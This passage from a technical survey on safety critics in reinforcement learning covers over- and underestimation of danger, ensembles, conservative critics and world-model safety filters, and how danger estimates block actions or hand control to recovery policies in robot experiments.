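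They then trained two estimators that learn from each other's values. When the two shared all their hidden layers, overestimation fell in 42 of the 57 games. When they were fully separate networks, the estimates were often too low. A danger critic with separate networks would tend to overestimate instead. The separate networks also performed worse, scoring 23 percent higher than Double DQN, compared with 31 percent for the version with shared layers. Giving each separate network its own replay buffer lowered the estimates further but substantially harmed performance.

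### The larger of two critics

Actor-critic methods for reward commonly train two critics and use the smaller estimate to counter overestimation. For cost, the larger estimate should be used instead, to avoid underestimating danger. Suppose two critics estimate the danger of an action whose true danger is 0.10, with independent errors spread evenly between −0.05 and +0.05. The larger estimate averages 0.117 and the smaller 0.083. Copying a reward critic's code without changing the rule therefore makes the danger estimate too low.

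Gao and colleagues tested using the larger of two critics' estimates in two navigation tasks. This reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, and they attribute the remainder to the correlation between the two networks. The calculation in the table below suggests a further reason. It gives the average of the lowest estimate when every action has a true danger of 0.10, the program uses the largest of several critics' estimates for each action, and the errors are as above.

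| Number of critics | 2 actions | 25 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.103 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.121 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.119 |

Two critics are enough to remove the bias when there are two actions, but with 25 actions the estimate is still a third too low. With ten critics, the estimate is too high in both cases. No fixed number of critics removes the bias in every state, because the right number depends on how many similar actions are available.

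The table assumes that the critics' errors are independent. If all the critics made the same errors, every row would be the same as the first.

### Ensembles

Engineers can set the degree of caution more finely with a larger group of critics, or *ensemble*. Wu and colleagues trained several cost critics on the same data, with different starting weights, and took the average of their estimates plus *k* times the standard deviation as the final estimate. Suppose four critics give an action 0.03, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.07. The average is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.014, so with *k* = 2 the final estimate is 0.078. If the limit is 0.07, the action is refused, although the average alone is below the limit.

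Without the added term (*k* = 0), Wu and colleagues' agent violated the limit much more often, and on two tasks it never settled on a policy that met it. A large *k* lowered the cost but could also reduce the reward. *Don't Trade Off Safety* uses the same formula and reports the same drawback, a smaller set of allowed policies. Wu and colleagues also changed the penalty so that the policy stays near a good solution. The agent then collects more data in that region, so the critics agree more and the added caution shrinks.

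The complete method was tested on a real advertising platform, where a program bids on behalf of advertisers and has to meet each one's target return. The bidding policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week it missed 17.3 percent of the targets, compared with 19.5 to 23.1 percent for four other methods, and brought in more than twice the payments of the best of them. Caution about cost did not reduce payments here, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ensemble.

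A filter can also use the largest cost estimate in an ensemble, so that one critic's underestimate can't make an action look safe. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with four estimates, but describes it as a heuristic and does not guarantee that the largest estimate is high enough.

An ensemble helps only where its critics' estimates differ. If none of the critics was trained on data containing a cost, they may all estimate a value near zero. Wu and colleagues saw a sign of this in a task where costs are rare. Early in training, the raised estimate was still not above the true cost.

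Li and colleagues use critics that predict a range of possible total costs instead of an average. The program pools and sorts all the critics' predictions, then discards the lowest. Discarding more makes the estimate more cautious. In four tasks where a robot has to run without breaking a speed limit, this kept the cost in tests well below the limit. In the navigation tasks, where costs and rewards are rare, discarding too many predictions could slow learning, so Li and colleagues kept all the predictions and based the penalty on the worst part of the range. In ten runs on each of five tasks, the estimation error converged to zero, while the other methods were either too cautious or unstable. Li and colleagues warn that pooling may make the critics too similar to each other, which would hide their uncertainty about unfamiliar situations.

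### Extra cost near remembered failures

Gao and colleagues' own correction raises the estimate only near states where something has already gone wrong. Their method, MICE, works as follows.

1. The program stores every state in which the last policy incurred a cost, after compressing it to a shorter list of numbers.
2. For each new state, it finds the ten most similar stored states. An identical state has a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 with distance.
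3. It adds up the ten similarities and takes the square root. After rescaling, this is the *intrinsic cost*, an artificial penalty for being near a past failure.
4. It adds the intrinsic cost, times a factor β, to the real cost in the critic's target.
5. It compares the critic's estimate with the discounted costs of sampled runs. If the estimate is too low, β rises. If it is too high, β falls.

The formula for β also contains γ raised to the number of updates so far, so the intrinsic cost eventually vanishes. Gao and colleagues use this to prove that the estimate converges to the true optimal value. The proof requires that values be stored in a table and that every action be tried in every state infinitely many times, so it does not extend to networks. They also prove a limit on how far one policy update can exceed the allowed cost, but this guarantee is also weak because it includes the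 same large term as Bharadhwaj and colleagues' result.

The correction was added to both CPO and PID Lagrangian. The main tests used eight simulated tasks. In four, a small robot or car drives to a goal or around a circle, and in the other four, a robot runs under a speed limit. Each method trained for ten million steps with six random seeds. The comparison methods were PID Lagrangian, one that projects each policy update back towards the cost limit, and two that include the remaining cost budget in the state.

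In the driving tasks, MICE violated the limit much less than the other methods and earned similar or higher rewards. In the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. The error in its estimates approached zero, and the estimates were well above those of the standard methods. MICE also reduced the bias more than using the larger of two critics' estimates did.

To test whether any increase in the estimate would do as well, Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants led to lower rewards than MICE, and a constant of 5 caused more violations than 3. A likely explanation is that a constant raises the estimates of safe and dangerous actions equally, so it doesn't help the actor learn which ones to avoid. If so, a correction for underestimation has to be larger for dangerous actions.

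The main drawback is that the agent has to fail before the memory contains anything. For tasks such as driving, where failures are impractical to collect, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing records. Searching for similar states also takes more computation as the memory grows. Because the memory holds only the last policy's failures, it shrinks as the agent improves, whereas the danger buffer in Lipton and colleagues' fear model discards nothing.

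### Critics that overestimate danger

Some researchers worry more about the opposite error. In *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025), the agent's reward is multiplied by a weight that falls to zero as the estimated total cost reaches the limit and becomes negative beyond it. An estimate that is too high would therefore punish harmless actions and discourage exploration. Zhang and Guo cap the estimate at the limit, and they start training with a limit twice as high as the real one, because the early estimates may be inaccurate. They also add a penalty to the critic's loss:

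$$\left(Q_C(s,a) - y\right)^2 + 0.1\, Q_C(s,a)^2$$

The penalty pulls every estimate towards zero. If the network can fit each situation separately, its best output is *y*/1.1 instead of the target *y*. Because the next target contains the reduced estimate, the reduction repeats at every step, and a discount factor of 0.99 behaves like 0.99/1.1 = 0.9. A cost of 1 that is certain to arrive in 20 steps is then estimated at 0.11 instead of 0.82. The penalty therefore makes the critic less pessimistic and also makes it discount distant costs more heavily.

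In Zhang and Guo's ablation on two navigation tasks, with three runs each, removing the penalty slowed learning and made the results more variable, although the final rewards were similar. The penalty therefore stabilises training, but Zhang and Guo did not compare the estimates with true costs, so it is unclear whether their critic would have overestimated without it. Their target averages over the policy's next actions instead of taking a minimum, so underestimation is less of a problem than in Q-learning, though an actor that avoids high estimates can still cause it.

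Timid behaviour does not prove that a critic is pessimistic. In a simulated overtaking task, Li and colleagues compared two agents with the same type of critic but different exploration. In 2,000 test drives, the first agent had 97 collisions and ran out of time in 887 drives, while the second had 99 collisions and never ran out of time. Each agent was trained only once, but the critics' design can't explain a difference this large.

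Whether a critic underestimates or overestimates danger depends mostly on how engineers build and train it. Underestimation is likely when the target takes a minimum or the actor is trained to lower the estimated cost, when many actions are about equally dangerous, and when costs are rare and the outputs start near zero. Overestimation is likely when the target uses next actions recorded during a reckless early period, when failures are oversampled without a correction to the loss, when training deliberately raises the estimated cost of unseen actions, or when a large ensemble uses the maximum of its estimates. A critic with a sigmoid output usually starts near 0.5, so its estimates of failure probability tend to begin too high, whereas the estimates of a cost critic without a sigmoid tend to begin too low.

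The same network can overestimate danger in some states and underestimate it in others. If its estimate is 0.01 too high in nine out of ten states and 0.09 too low in the tenth, the average error is zero, even though the tenth state may be the most dangerous.

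## Errors on actions and situations missing from the data

A safety critic can match every record in its training data and still be wrong about actions and situations the data leave out. An action may be missing because nobody tried it in that state. A missing situation might be a room the robot has never entered, or its usual room after worn brakes have changed the results of familiar actions. If the critic trains on futures predicted by a world model, gaps in that model's data can also lead it to predict futures that could never happen. A remedy for one of these gaps may not fix the others.

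### Why an untried action still gets a score

A table of estimates leaves the entry for an untried action at its starting value. A network outputs an estimate for any input, and for an untried action it computes that estimate from weights trained on other actions. The output alone gives no way to tell this estimate from one based on a thousand records.

Suppose the records from the ledge include many robots that crossed and many that turned back, but none that jumped. Crossing failed 10 percent of the time and turning back failed 2 percent. A jump would fail 60 percent of the time, but the network might give it a score of 0. A target that assumes the robot will act as safely as possible afterward uses the lowest score at the ledge, so the target for the short way, which leads to the ledge, is 0 instead of 0.02. The error then spreads to every earlier action that leads there. More training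 on the same data doesn't remove it, because the data has no jumps that would raise the score.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this *extrapolation error* and warns that the estimate for such a next action "may be arbitrarily bad". *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) explains that training never directly reduces the errors on actions outside the data, although the targets use them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from the bias caused by taking the best of several noisy estimates. More data of the same kind would reduce the noise but would still contain no jumps.

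*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* points out that an agent that is still collecting data can correct such errors by acting on them. Correcting a reward estimate this way leads to a disappointing result, but to correct a danger estimate, a robot has to make the dangerous jump and fall. A critic that learns only from fixed records can't correct its errors this way, and the problem is worse with small datasets because they lack more of the possible actions.

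Actions with few records cause a milder version of the same error. If three robots crossed the ledge and none fell, the recorded risk is 0, but a true risk of 10 percent would produce the same result 73 percent of the time. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) notes that giving some records more weight doesn't help with actions that have no records.

One solution is to build targets only from recorded actions, as the SARSA target does. But the resulting estimates reflect the average behaviour in the data, and *V-OCBF* (2025), a method for learning safety filters from fixed records, found that fitting the average makes the safe region too small. It uses *expectile regression* instead, which gives more weight to errors in one direction. Suppose half of the recorded robots at the ledge crossed and half turned back, and the average risk is 0.06. If targets below the estimate count nine times as much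 as targets above it, the estimate settles at 0.028, close to the 0.02 of the safer action. The network never has to score a jump. If chance also affects the targets, however, the same weighting gives lucky outcomes too much weight and makes the estimate too low.

Another solution is to restrict the policy. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* lets the policy choose only actions that occur in the data, but in any proportion. The robot at the ledge could then always turn back, even if half of the recorded robots crossed, but it could not jump.

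Both solutions keep inaccurate scores out of the training targets, but they don't make the score for jumping more accurate. A filter has to use that score whenever another policy proposes a jump.

### Raising the score of unfamiliar actions

The conservative safety critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues deliberately overestimates the danger of actions that the data don't support. It adds a term to the usual squared error:

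$$L = \alpha\left(-\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \pi}\left[Q_F(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\left[Q_F(s,a)\right]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\left(Q_F(s,a) - y\right)^2\right]$$

D is the replay buffer, π is the current policy and *y* is the usual target. Minimising this loss raises the scores of actions the current policy would choose and lowers the scores of actions in the buffer, and the weight α sets the strength of both effects. The two effects cancel if the policy chooses exactly what the buffer contains.

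If the network could set each score separately, the loss would be smallest at

$$Q_F(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where β is the action's share of the records in that state. Suppose α is 0.05 and the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. An action that makes up 10 percent of the records gets a score 0.2 above its target. The other action, with 90 percent of the records, gets a score about 0.02 below its target. The average over the policy's choices is too high by 0.09, but a filter checks individual actions, and one of them now looks slightly safer than it is. For an action with no records, nothing in the loss stops the score from rising, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap it at 1.

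With this overestimation included, their limit on the failure probability after a policy update becomes

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \chi + \zeta + T - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here χ is the failure probability that the user allows, and ζ is the error from measuring the old policy's failure rate on a limited number of samples. T, the large term from the earlier calculation, grows with the limit δ on each policy update and with ε_C, the largest change in expected danger. The new term, Δ, is the average amount by which the critic overstates the danger that the policy's choices add. A larger Δ lowers the limit. With a large enough α, the failure probability should stay below χ.

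This condition is hard to meet. Bharadhwaj and colleagues assume the worst possible ε_C, which is 2, so Δ has to exceed 2√(2δ)γ/(1 − γ), or 28 when γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. But scores lie between 0 and 1, so Δ can never exceed 2. Even with Δ = 2, δ would have to be below about 0.00005, which would allow only tiny policy updates.

The proof also assumes that every action the agent takes has a score below a threshold. In the algorithm, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and, if none scores below the threshold, takes the one with the lowest score, which violates this assumption. The proof also doesn't account for the network's errors early in training, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge, so it explains why overestimation helps but doesn't guarantee that a real system is safe.

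They tested the method in simulation on five tasks. A point and a car each had to cross a maze with traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without leaving a marked area in another, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The allowed failure probability was 3 percent. They compared the method with an agent without any safety measure, one with a penalty of 10 for each failure, CPO, and an agent whose safety critic was an ensemble trained without the extra term.

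The conservative critic reduced failures during training by up to 50 percent compared with earlier safety methods, with similar or better task rewards. CPO and the ensemble also reached almost no failures, but much later. The conservative critic's advantage therefore came early in training, when data are scarcest and extrapolation errors are most likely.

### When the same action has a new result

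Overestimating the danger of unfamiliar actions doesn't help when the results of familiar actions change. A robot with worn brakes may see the same corridor and choose the same speed as before, but it now needs twice the distance to stop. The state doesn't include the wear, so it no longer has the Markov property, and a critic trained on the old data gives the same danger estimate as before.

The error can go in either direction. Ju and colleagues compared two critics for their four-legged robot. One scored only states, so its filter needed a model of the robot's normal dynamics to predict where an action would lead. The other scored the state and action together. When the robot's real behaviour differed greatly from the model, the filter with the state-only critic either intervened too often or missed imminent falls, depending on the direction of the mismatch. The critic that scored the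 state and action together was more robust.

Luo and colleagues assume that the dynamics will change, so their method, MESA, prepares the critic to adapt quickly. Suppose an action fails 2 percent of the time on a machine with new brakes and 30 percent of the time on one with worn brakes. A critic trained on equal amounts of data from both machines scores the action 0.16, which is wrong for each. MESA looks for starting weights from which a few updates produce the right score on either machine.

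1. The program takes logs from one of the training machines and makes a copy of the critic with one update on those logs.
2. It measures the updated copy's error on that machine and changes the *original* weights so that this error would have been smaller. It repeats this across all the training machines.
3. When a new machine arrives, it updates the critic on a small dataset from that machine and trains a backup policy on the same data.
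4. The robot starts its task with this critic and backup policy and keeps updating both.

Luo and colleagues compared MESA with a critic trained on all the training datasets together and then updated on the new machine's data. They tested both on two navigation tasks, a cart with a pole of a new length, and two simulated running robots that had lost power in a joint. For the two-legged runner, the four training datasets had about 400,000 steps each, and the new machine's data had 40,000.

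MESA had clearly fewer violations on the two running robots, where losing a different joint changes which movements are safe. The gap was small in the navigation tasks. Luo and colleagues suspect that the safe behaviours there were nearly the same on every machine, so the pooled critic was already adequate. MESA also did better when the joints of the two-legged runner kept 50 to 95 percent of their power, although every training machine had completely lost power in a joint.

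The small dataset is the hardest part to collect. For the two-legged runner it contained 2,400 steps in violation, probably too many to risk on a real robot. A quarter of the data gave nearly the same results, but with an eighth the critic became noticeably less accurate. Violations also made up 3.5 to 28 percent of the steps in the logs, many more than a working robot would produce. MESA therefore suits robots that can fail without serious consequences, or new machines whose early failures somebody has already recorded.

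### A safety value inside a world model

Many hazards, such as spilling, have no simulator, and trying them out on a real robot is expensive. The *latent safety filter* of Nakamura and colleagues trains instead in a world model, which compresses camera images into a *latent state* (a list of numbers) and predicts the next latent state for any action. An actor and critic learn the worst future margin from these predictions, using margins from the failure classifier described earlier. During use, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action, and a safety policy takes over if the value of that result is too low.

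The method works well on the simulated car, where the data cover the task. The car's world model learned from 2,000 runs with random steering. The safety policy then avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting positions where an exact solution could avoid it. A policy with access to the car's true position and heading avoided it from 246.

Nakamura and colleagues then removed all right turns from the data. The critic now rated a state as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. The missing escapes made the critic too cautious, but hazards missing from the data make it underestimate danger.

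In the simulated block task, a robot arm that had learned to lift the middle block toppled a neighbouring block in 18 of 50 runs. The latent filter reduced this to 10 runs, and the arm finished the task in all the others. A critic trained with Srinivasan and colleagues' method in the same world model, with a threshold of 0.1, reduced it to 14.

For the real bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues wanted a robot that would reliably make mistakes, so they trained it on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag from its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. Without the seal, the robot spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced this to 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. A second robot, trained on careful lifts, spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter didn't prevent spills by stopping everything.

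Nakamura and colleagues also replayed a movement known to cause a spill, using bags that were not in the filter's training data. The filter still prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. With M&M's, whose bags are stiffer, it failed for two varieties, intervening too late for one of them. They suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar, while the part that predicts movement had learned only how a Skittles bag behaves. If so, a test that changes only the appearance of a scene can make a filter look more general than it is.

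The definition of failure can also be missing from the data. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, trained three latent filters, each with its own forbidden region, for a robot that sweeps objects across a table. None of the filters reacted when the robot swept objects through an area between two of these regions. A single filter that takes a picture of the forbidden outcome as an extra input did detect this, but it works only with pictures from the world model's training data.

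### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

A world model's predictions can omit a hazard that is missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a car whose training data never showed it entering one of two forbidden regions. When the world model predicted a drive into that region, the car in the predicted images suddenly jumped to a safe place. A critic trained on such predictions learns that driving into the region is harmless. Checking the predicted state alone would not reveal the error, because the state after the jump looks ordinary.

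UNISafe instead checks the step from one latent state to the next. It trains several networks to predict the average and spread of the next latent state from the current state and action. The uncertainty score *u* is the entropy of the pooled predictions minus the average entropy of the individual ones, where entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. The subtraction separates uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to missing knowledge. If every network predicts that a box will slide 10 centimetres, give or take 5, the pooled prediction is no wider than each individual one, and *u* is 0. If one predicts 10 centimetres and another 40, each with a small spread, *u* is high.

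A step whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold ε counts as a failure. The new margin is

$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \kappa\,(\epsilon - u)\right\}$$

where ℓ(*z*) is the old margin and κ is a scaling constant. The reachability equation then carries this margin back to earlier states, as it does with any failure. The filter therefore steers away before the robot reaches a state where an unpredictable step is unavoidable. An alarm that only detects unfamiliar states would not give the robot anything to do.

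For a car that had never entered the forbidden region in 1,000 training runs, the filter correctly classified 95 percent of the unsafe states and 93 percent of the safe ones. The threshold came from held-out runs, and raising it by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states classified correctly to 43 percent.

In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives the results for 1,000 starting positions. The last column is the share of steps in which the filter replaced the robot's action.

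| Method | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| CQL loss | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| COMBO loss | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a simpler uncertainty score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Bharadhwaj and colleagues derived their loss by reversing a sign in CQL. Seo and colleagues adapted CQL and COMBO, a related conservative method, to the reachability equation, and both did worse than the plain latent filter. COMBO replaced more than half of the robot's actions and prevented no failures overall. Seo and colleagues conclude that conservatism alone can't replace finding out which states lead to failure. The earlier success of conservative critics is consistent with this, because Bharadhwaj and colleagues' agents kept collecting data and could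 correct errors that remain in a critic trained on fixed records.

Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot playing Jenga, using 720 training runs, 90 of which ended with a collapsed tower. When they replayed 50 failed runs, the tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the plain latent filter. They warn that a prediction can be wrong even for a familiar state and action.

### When the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction

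Cao and Bansal tested this weakness with a simulated car that learned to avoid obstacles from 1,500 runs on an ordinary surface. They then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The car crashed with both the plain latent filter and UNISafe. The uncertainty score stayed below its threshold until the collision and was no higher inside the zone than outside.

This failure was unavoidable because an ensemble's disagreement depends only on the state and action it receives. If those look the same as in training, its members agree as they did in training, even if the ground has changed. ACoFi, which tightens the filter's threshold when the critic's value differs from its training target, failed too, because both numbers came from the same wrong world model and matched.

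Cao and Bansal instead compare predictions with what happens.

1. At every step, the program measures the distance between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one that the new camera image gives.
2. It uses the recent distances to choose a radius, up to a fixed maximum. At the start, when it has few observations, it uses the maximum.
3. It predicts the result of the next proposed action and searches all latent states within that radius for the one with the lowest safety value.
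4. The filter uses this lowest value in place of the value of the prediction itself.

When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, the radius grew, the value fell, and the safety policy steered away in time.

In the hardware test, a robot arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed successful and failed runs under three conditions with four filters, 480 runs in all. The first condition matched training, and all the filters prevented many of the failures. In the second, the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan. UNISafe did well because the movement was unfamiliar, and Cao and Bansal's own filter also did well, but the plain latent filter and ACoFi prevented few failures. In the third, the filters received old camera images, and Cao and Bansal's filter rescued twice as many runs as the best of the others.

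Their method can react only after a prediction has gone wrong. If the slippery zone began right in front of the obstacle, the first large error might come too late. With the search, each decision takes about 40 milliseconds instead of 17 to 18, which is still fast enough for the robot's 15 decisions a second. Their proof limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius but doesn't limit the failure rate. It also assumes that new runs resemble the runs used to set the maximum radius, and a filter's own interventions can break that assumption.

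An ensemble can flag an unfamiliar action before the robot takes it, and prediction errors reveal changed dynamics afterwards. A robot that may encounter both problems therefore needs both signals.

### What caution costs

In the table above, replacing the plain latent filter with UNISafe prevented 10 failures in every 100 runs but left 7 more runs unfinished. The simpler uncertainty score, which doesn't separate chance from missing knowledge, prevented only 2 more failures than UNISafe and left another 20 runs unfinished. That is ten more unfinished runs for each additional failure avoided, compared with less than one for UNISafe. Nakamura and colleagues saw a similar jump when they lowered the threshold of Srinivasan and colleagues' critic from 0.1 to 0.05. Failures fell from 14 to 11 in 50 runs, but unfinished runs rose from 2 to 35.

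A filter that treats unfamiliar states as failures can also keep a robot from finishing its task. Cao and Bansal tested one such filter, UNISafe, on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They deliberately made the world model inaccurate, for instance by delaying its camera images. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but the arm often stalled because the ensemble kept flagging its state as unfamiliar and the filter kept switching to the safety policy. Cao and Bansal's own method doesn't treat unfamiliar states as failures, so it could hand back control once the arm had moved away from the vase. It had the highest success rate, though it too left more runs unfinished than in normal conditions.

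Caution slows learning as well. With a lower allowed failure probability χ, Bharadhwaj and colleagues' agents failed less but earned reward more slowly.

The filter used by Bharadhwaj and colleagues can also run out of acceptable actions. Its threshold is (1 − γ)(χ − *v*), where *v* is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and *v* = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If *v* rises above 0.03, the threshold becomes negative, and no action can pass because its estimated failure probability can't be below zero. The agent then takes the action with the lowest score, so when it has been failing most, its safety depends entirely on the critic's ranking of the actions. Even with χ = 0, which keeps the threshold at or below zero, the researchers saw quite a few failures, mainly early in training, when the critic was least accurate.

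Some of a latent safety filter's caution comes from the latent state, because the filter can't distinguish situations that the encoder has merged. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure this caution.

Cao and Bansal argue that failures are worse than unfinished runs, because a broken vase is permanent but a stalled arm can try again. This holds for a robot arm over a table, which is safe when it stops. A drone that hovers until its battery is empty will crash, so if these experiments had used a drone, the unfinished runs would have to count as failures too.

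## Using the estimate to block, replace or discourage actions

Engineers can use a danger estimate to block an action, hand control to a backup policy, or train the agent to avoid dangerous behaviour. Many systems combine two of these methods.

### Refusing actions above a threshold

An agent with a finite list of actions can take the one with the highest task value among those whose estimated danger is at most a threshold ε:

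$$a = \arg\max_{a:\ Q_F(s,a) \le \epsilon} Q_R(s,a)$$

Suppose a delivery robot chooses the action with the highest task value among those whose estimated danger is below a threshold. Its task values are 9 for running, 7 for walking and 2 for waiting, and the estimated dangers are 0.12, 0.03 and 0.01. The robot walks if the threshold is 0.05, runs if it is 0.15 and waits if it is 0.02.

For continuous actions, Srinivasan and colleagues sample several candidates from the task policy and filter them by estimated danger. Like Bharadhwaj and colleagues, they fall back on the candidate with the lowest estimate if none passes. In their experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot, but it earned little further reward in that episode.

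Refusing an action requires no retraining and works even when the task policy's internals are inaccessible. It suits situations where the policy can usually propose a harmless alternative, but a car that is already skidding may have none.

### Discouraging dangerous actions during training

Engineers can also put the estimate into the training objective. The policy then maximises Q_R − λ(Q_F − ε), where λ is an adjustable penalty weight called a *Lagrange multiplier*. Many methods use the same kind of weight to limit an expected cumulative cost.

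After each policy update, the program changes the weight by a step size η times the amount by which the policy's average estimated danger exceeds the limit, and never lets it fall below zero:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\left(\bar{Q}_F - \epsilon\right)\right)$$

Suppose a shortcut earns 10 points with a 6 percent risk, a detour earns 8 points with a 1 percent risk, and the limit is 5 percent. With a penalty weight of λ, the shortcut is worth 10 − 0.06λ and the detour 8 − 0.01λ, so the robot takes the shortcut until λ passes 40. It then takes the detour until λ falls back below 40. Because λ falls four times as fast on the detour as it rises on the shortcut, the robot takes the shortcut in four updates out of five. Its risk averages 5 percent but is above the limit most of the time. A filter with the same threshold would block the shortcut every time.

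The multiplier therefore suits harm that only has to stay under a limit on average, such as wear or energy use. It also suits an agent that must later run without a critic, because the policy itself learns to be cautious. It is a poor choice when a single failure is unacceptable, since λ needs time to grow and the agent is unsafe in the meantime. The best starting weight also depends on the task, and ranged from 10 to 5,000 when Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned a Lagrangian method for seven tasks.

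Zhang and Guo, who multiply the reward by a weight that depends on the estimated total cost, avoid tuning λ. If *C* is the cost so far plus the critic's estimate of the cost to come, and *d* is the limit, their weight is

$$f(C) = \frac{b^{d}}{b^{d}-1}\left(1 - b^{\,C-d}\right)$$

With *b* = 3 and *d* = 25, the weight is 0.996 at a cost of 20, 0.67 at 24, 0 at 25 and −2 at 26. The cost includes expected future cost because a penalty based only on past cost leaves out violations that are about to happen. The formula needs positive rewards. If the agent loses a point per step, a weight of −2 turns that loss into a gain of 2, which rewards the agent for going over the limit.

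### Learning a new task behind a filter

The method of Srinivasan and colleagues, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), combines refusal with a Lagrange multiplier. It has two phases.

1. In *pre-training*, the agent learns an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable. The policy and the critic train side by side. To gather data for the critic, the program picks actions that score just below the threshold, since these show most clearly where safe behaviour ends.
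2. In *fine-tuning*, the agent learns the real task. It acts only through the filter, and its objective includes the term λ(ε − Q_F), which teaches the policy to propose actions that the filter will accept.

The experiments compared SQRL with an agent without a safety critic and four earlier safety methods on three simulated tasks. In the first, a "drunk spider" with random errors in its movements has to reach a goal, either straight across a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer route around them. Every method learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL did so safely, with a fall rate of 1 percent during fine-tuning. In the second, a four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres a second had to reach 0.4. With SQRL it fell about 5 percent of the time, and without the critic it fell about three times as often. In the third, a five-fingered hand had to turn a cube further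 than it had in pre-training. SQRL dropped the cube least often, but the agent without a critic became better at turning it.

The spider also shows the effect of the threshold. With ε = 0.05 it took the long way round, and with ε = 0.2 it crossed between the pits, consistently over several trials. Srinivasan and colleagues describe 0.2 as a maximum failure probability, but the critic discounted future failures by a factor of 0.65 per step in this task. An action that is certain to lead to a fall four steps later therefore scores 0.65⁴, or 0.18, and is allowed. Even with the stricter threshold, an action is allowed if the certain fall is seven steps away. With SQRL's default settings, a discount factor of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, the critic blocks an action that is certain to lead to failure only if the failure is at most six steps away, and an episode of walking lasts up to 500 steps.

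SQRL's guarantee rests on four assumptions, including an exact critic and no small direct risks of failure. Together, they nearly rule out failure. Any step that could lead directly to failure would carry a substantial risk, so the critic would identify it and the filter would block it. Even then, discounting can let a risky step through. With the default settings, a step with a 12 percent chance of immediate failure scores 0.084 and passes the filter.

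The experiments don't fully meet the proof's assumptions. With random errors near a lava pit, a fall can be very unlikely but still possible. The faster walk and the larger turn can lead to states that never came up in pre-training. The program also needs its rule for when no candidate passes, a case the proof excludes. The low fall rates are therefore evidence about these three tasks, and the proof adds little to that evidence.

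### Handing control to a backup policy

Instead of looking for another action from the same policy, the program can switch to a different one:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_F(s, a_{\text{task}}) \le \epsilon \\ a_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The backup can be a fixed manoeuvre, such as braking, or a learned policy. Switching to a backup is useful when doing nothing is dangerous or when the task policy may not produce a safe action. It works only if the backup can still prevent the failure when it takes over.

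In Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues train the task policy on reward alone and train the backup, which they call the recovery policy, to minimise the critic's estimate, so neither policy has to balance the two goals. *FAITH* splits the goals between policies in the same way. When no action meets its safety condition, its filter prioritises the less harmful action.

Suppose the task policy behind such a switch proposes to cross the ledge, and the recovery policy turns the robot back instead. If the training record lists turning back as the action, the task policy never learns what its proposal led to and may keep proposing to cross. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore pair the proposal to cross with the reward and next state that turning back produced, so the task policy learns that proposing to cross does not get the robot across. The critic's records must keep the action the robot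 took, or the critic would learn that crossing is harmless.

Recovery RL was tested on six simulated tasks: two courses with obstacles, a maze, the same kind of maze seen only through images, and two tasks in which an arm lifts a block from among others, one of them with a second arm moving through the workspace. In the physical test, a da Vinci surgical robot that saw the scene only through a camera had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles.

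The score was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in simulation and 3 times as high on the robot. Nearly all the competing methods, including SQRL, used the same pre-trained critic, so the differences come mainly from how each method acted on the estimate. The score exaggerates small differences when violations are rare, because the first violation halves it. The robot experiment had only three runs per method and two competitors, an agent without constraints and one with a Lagrange multiplier.

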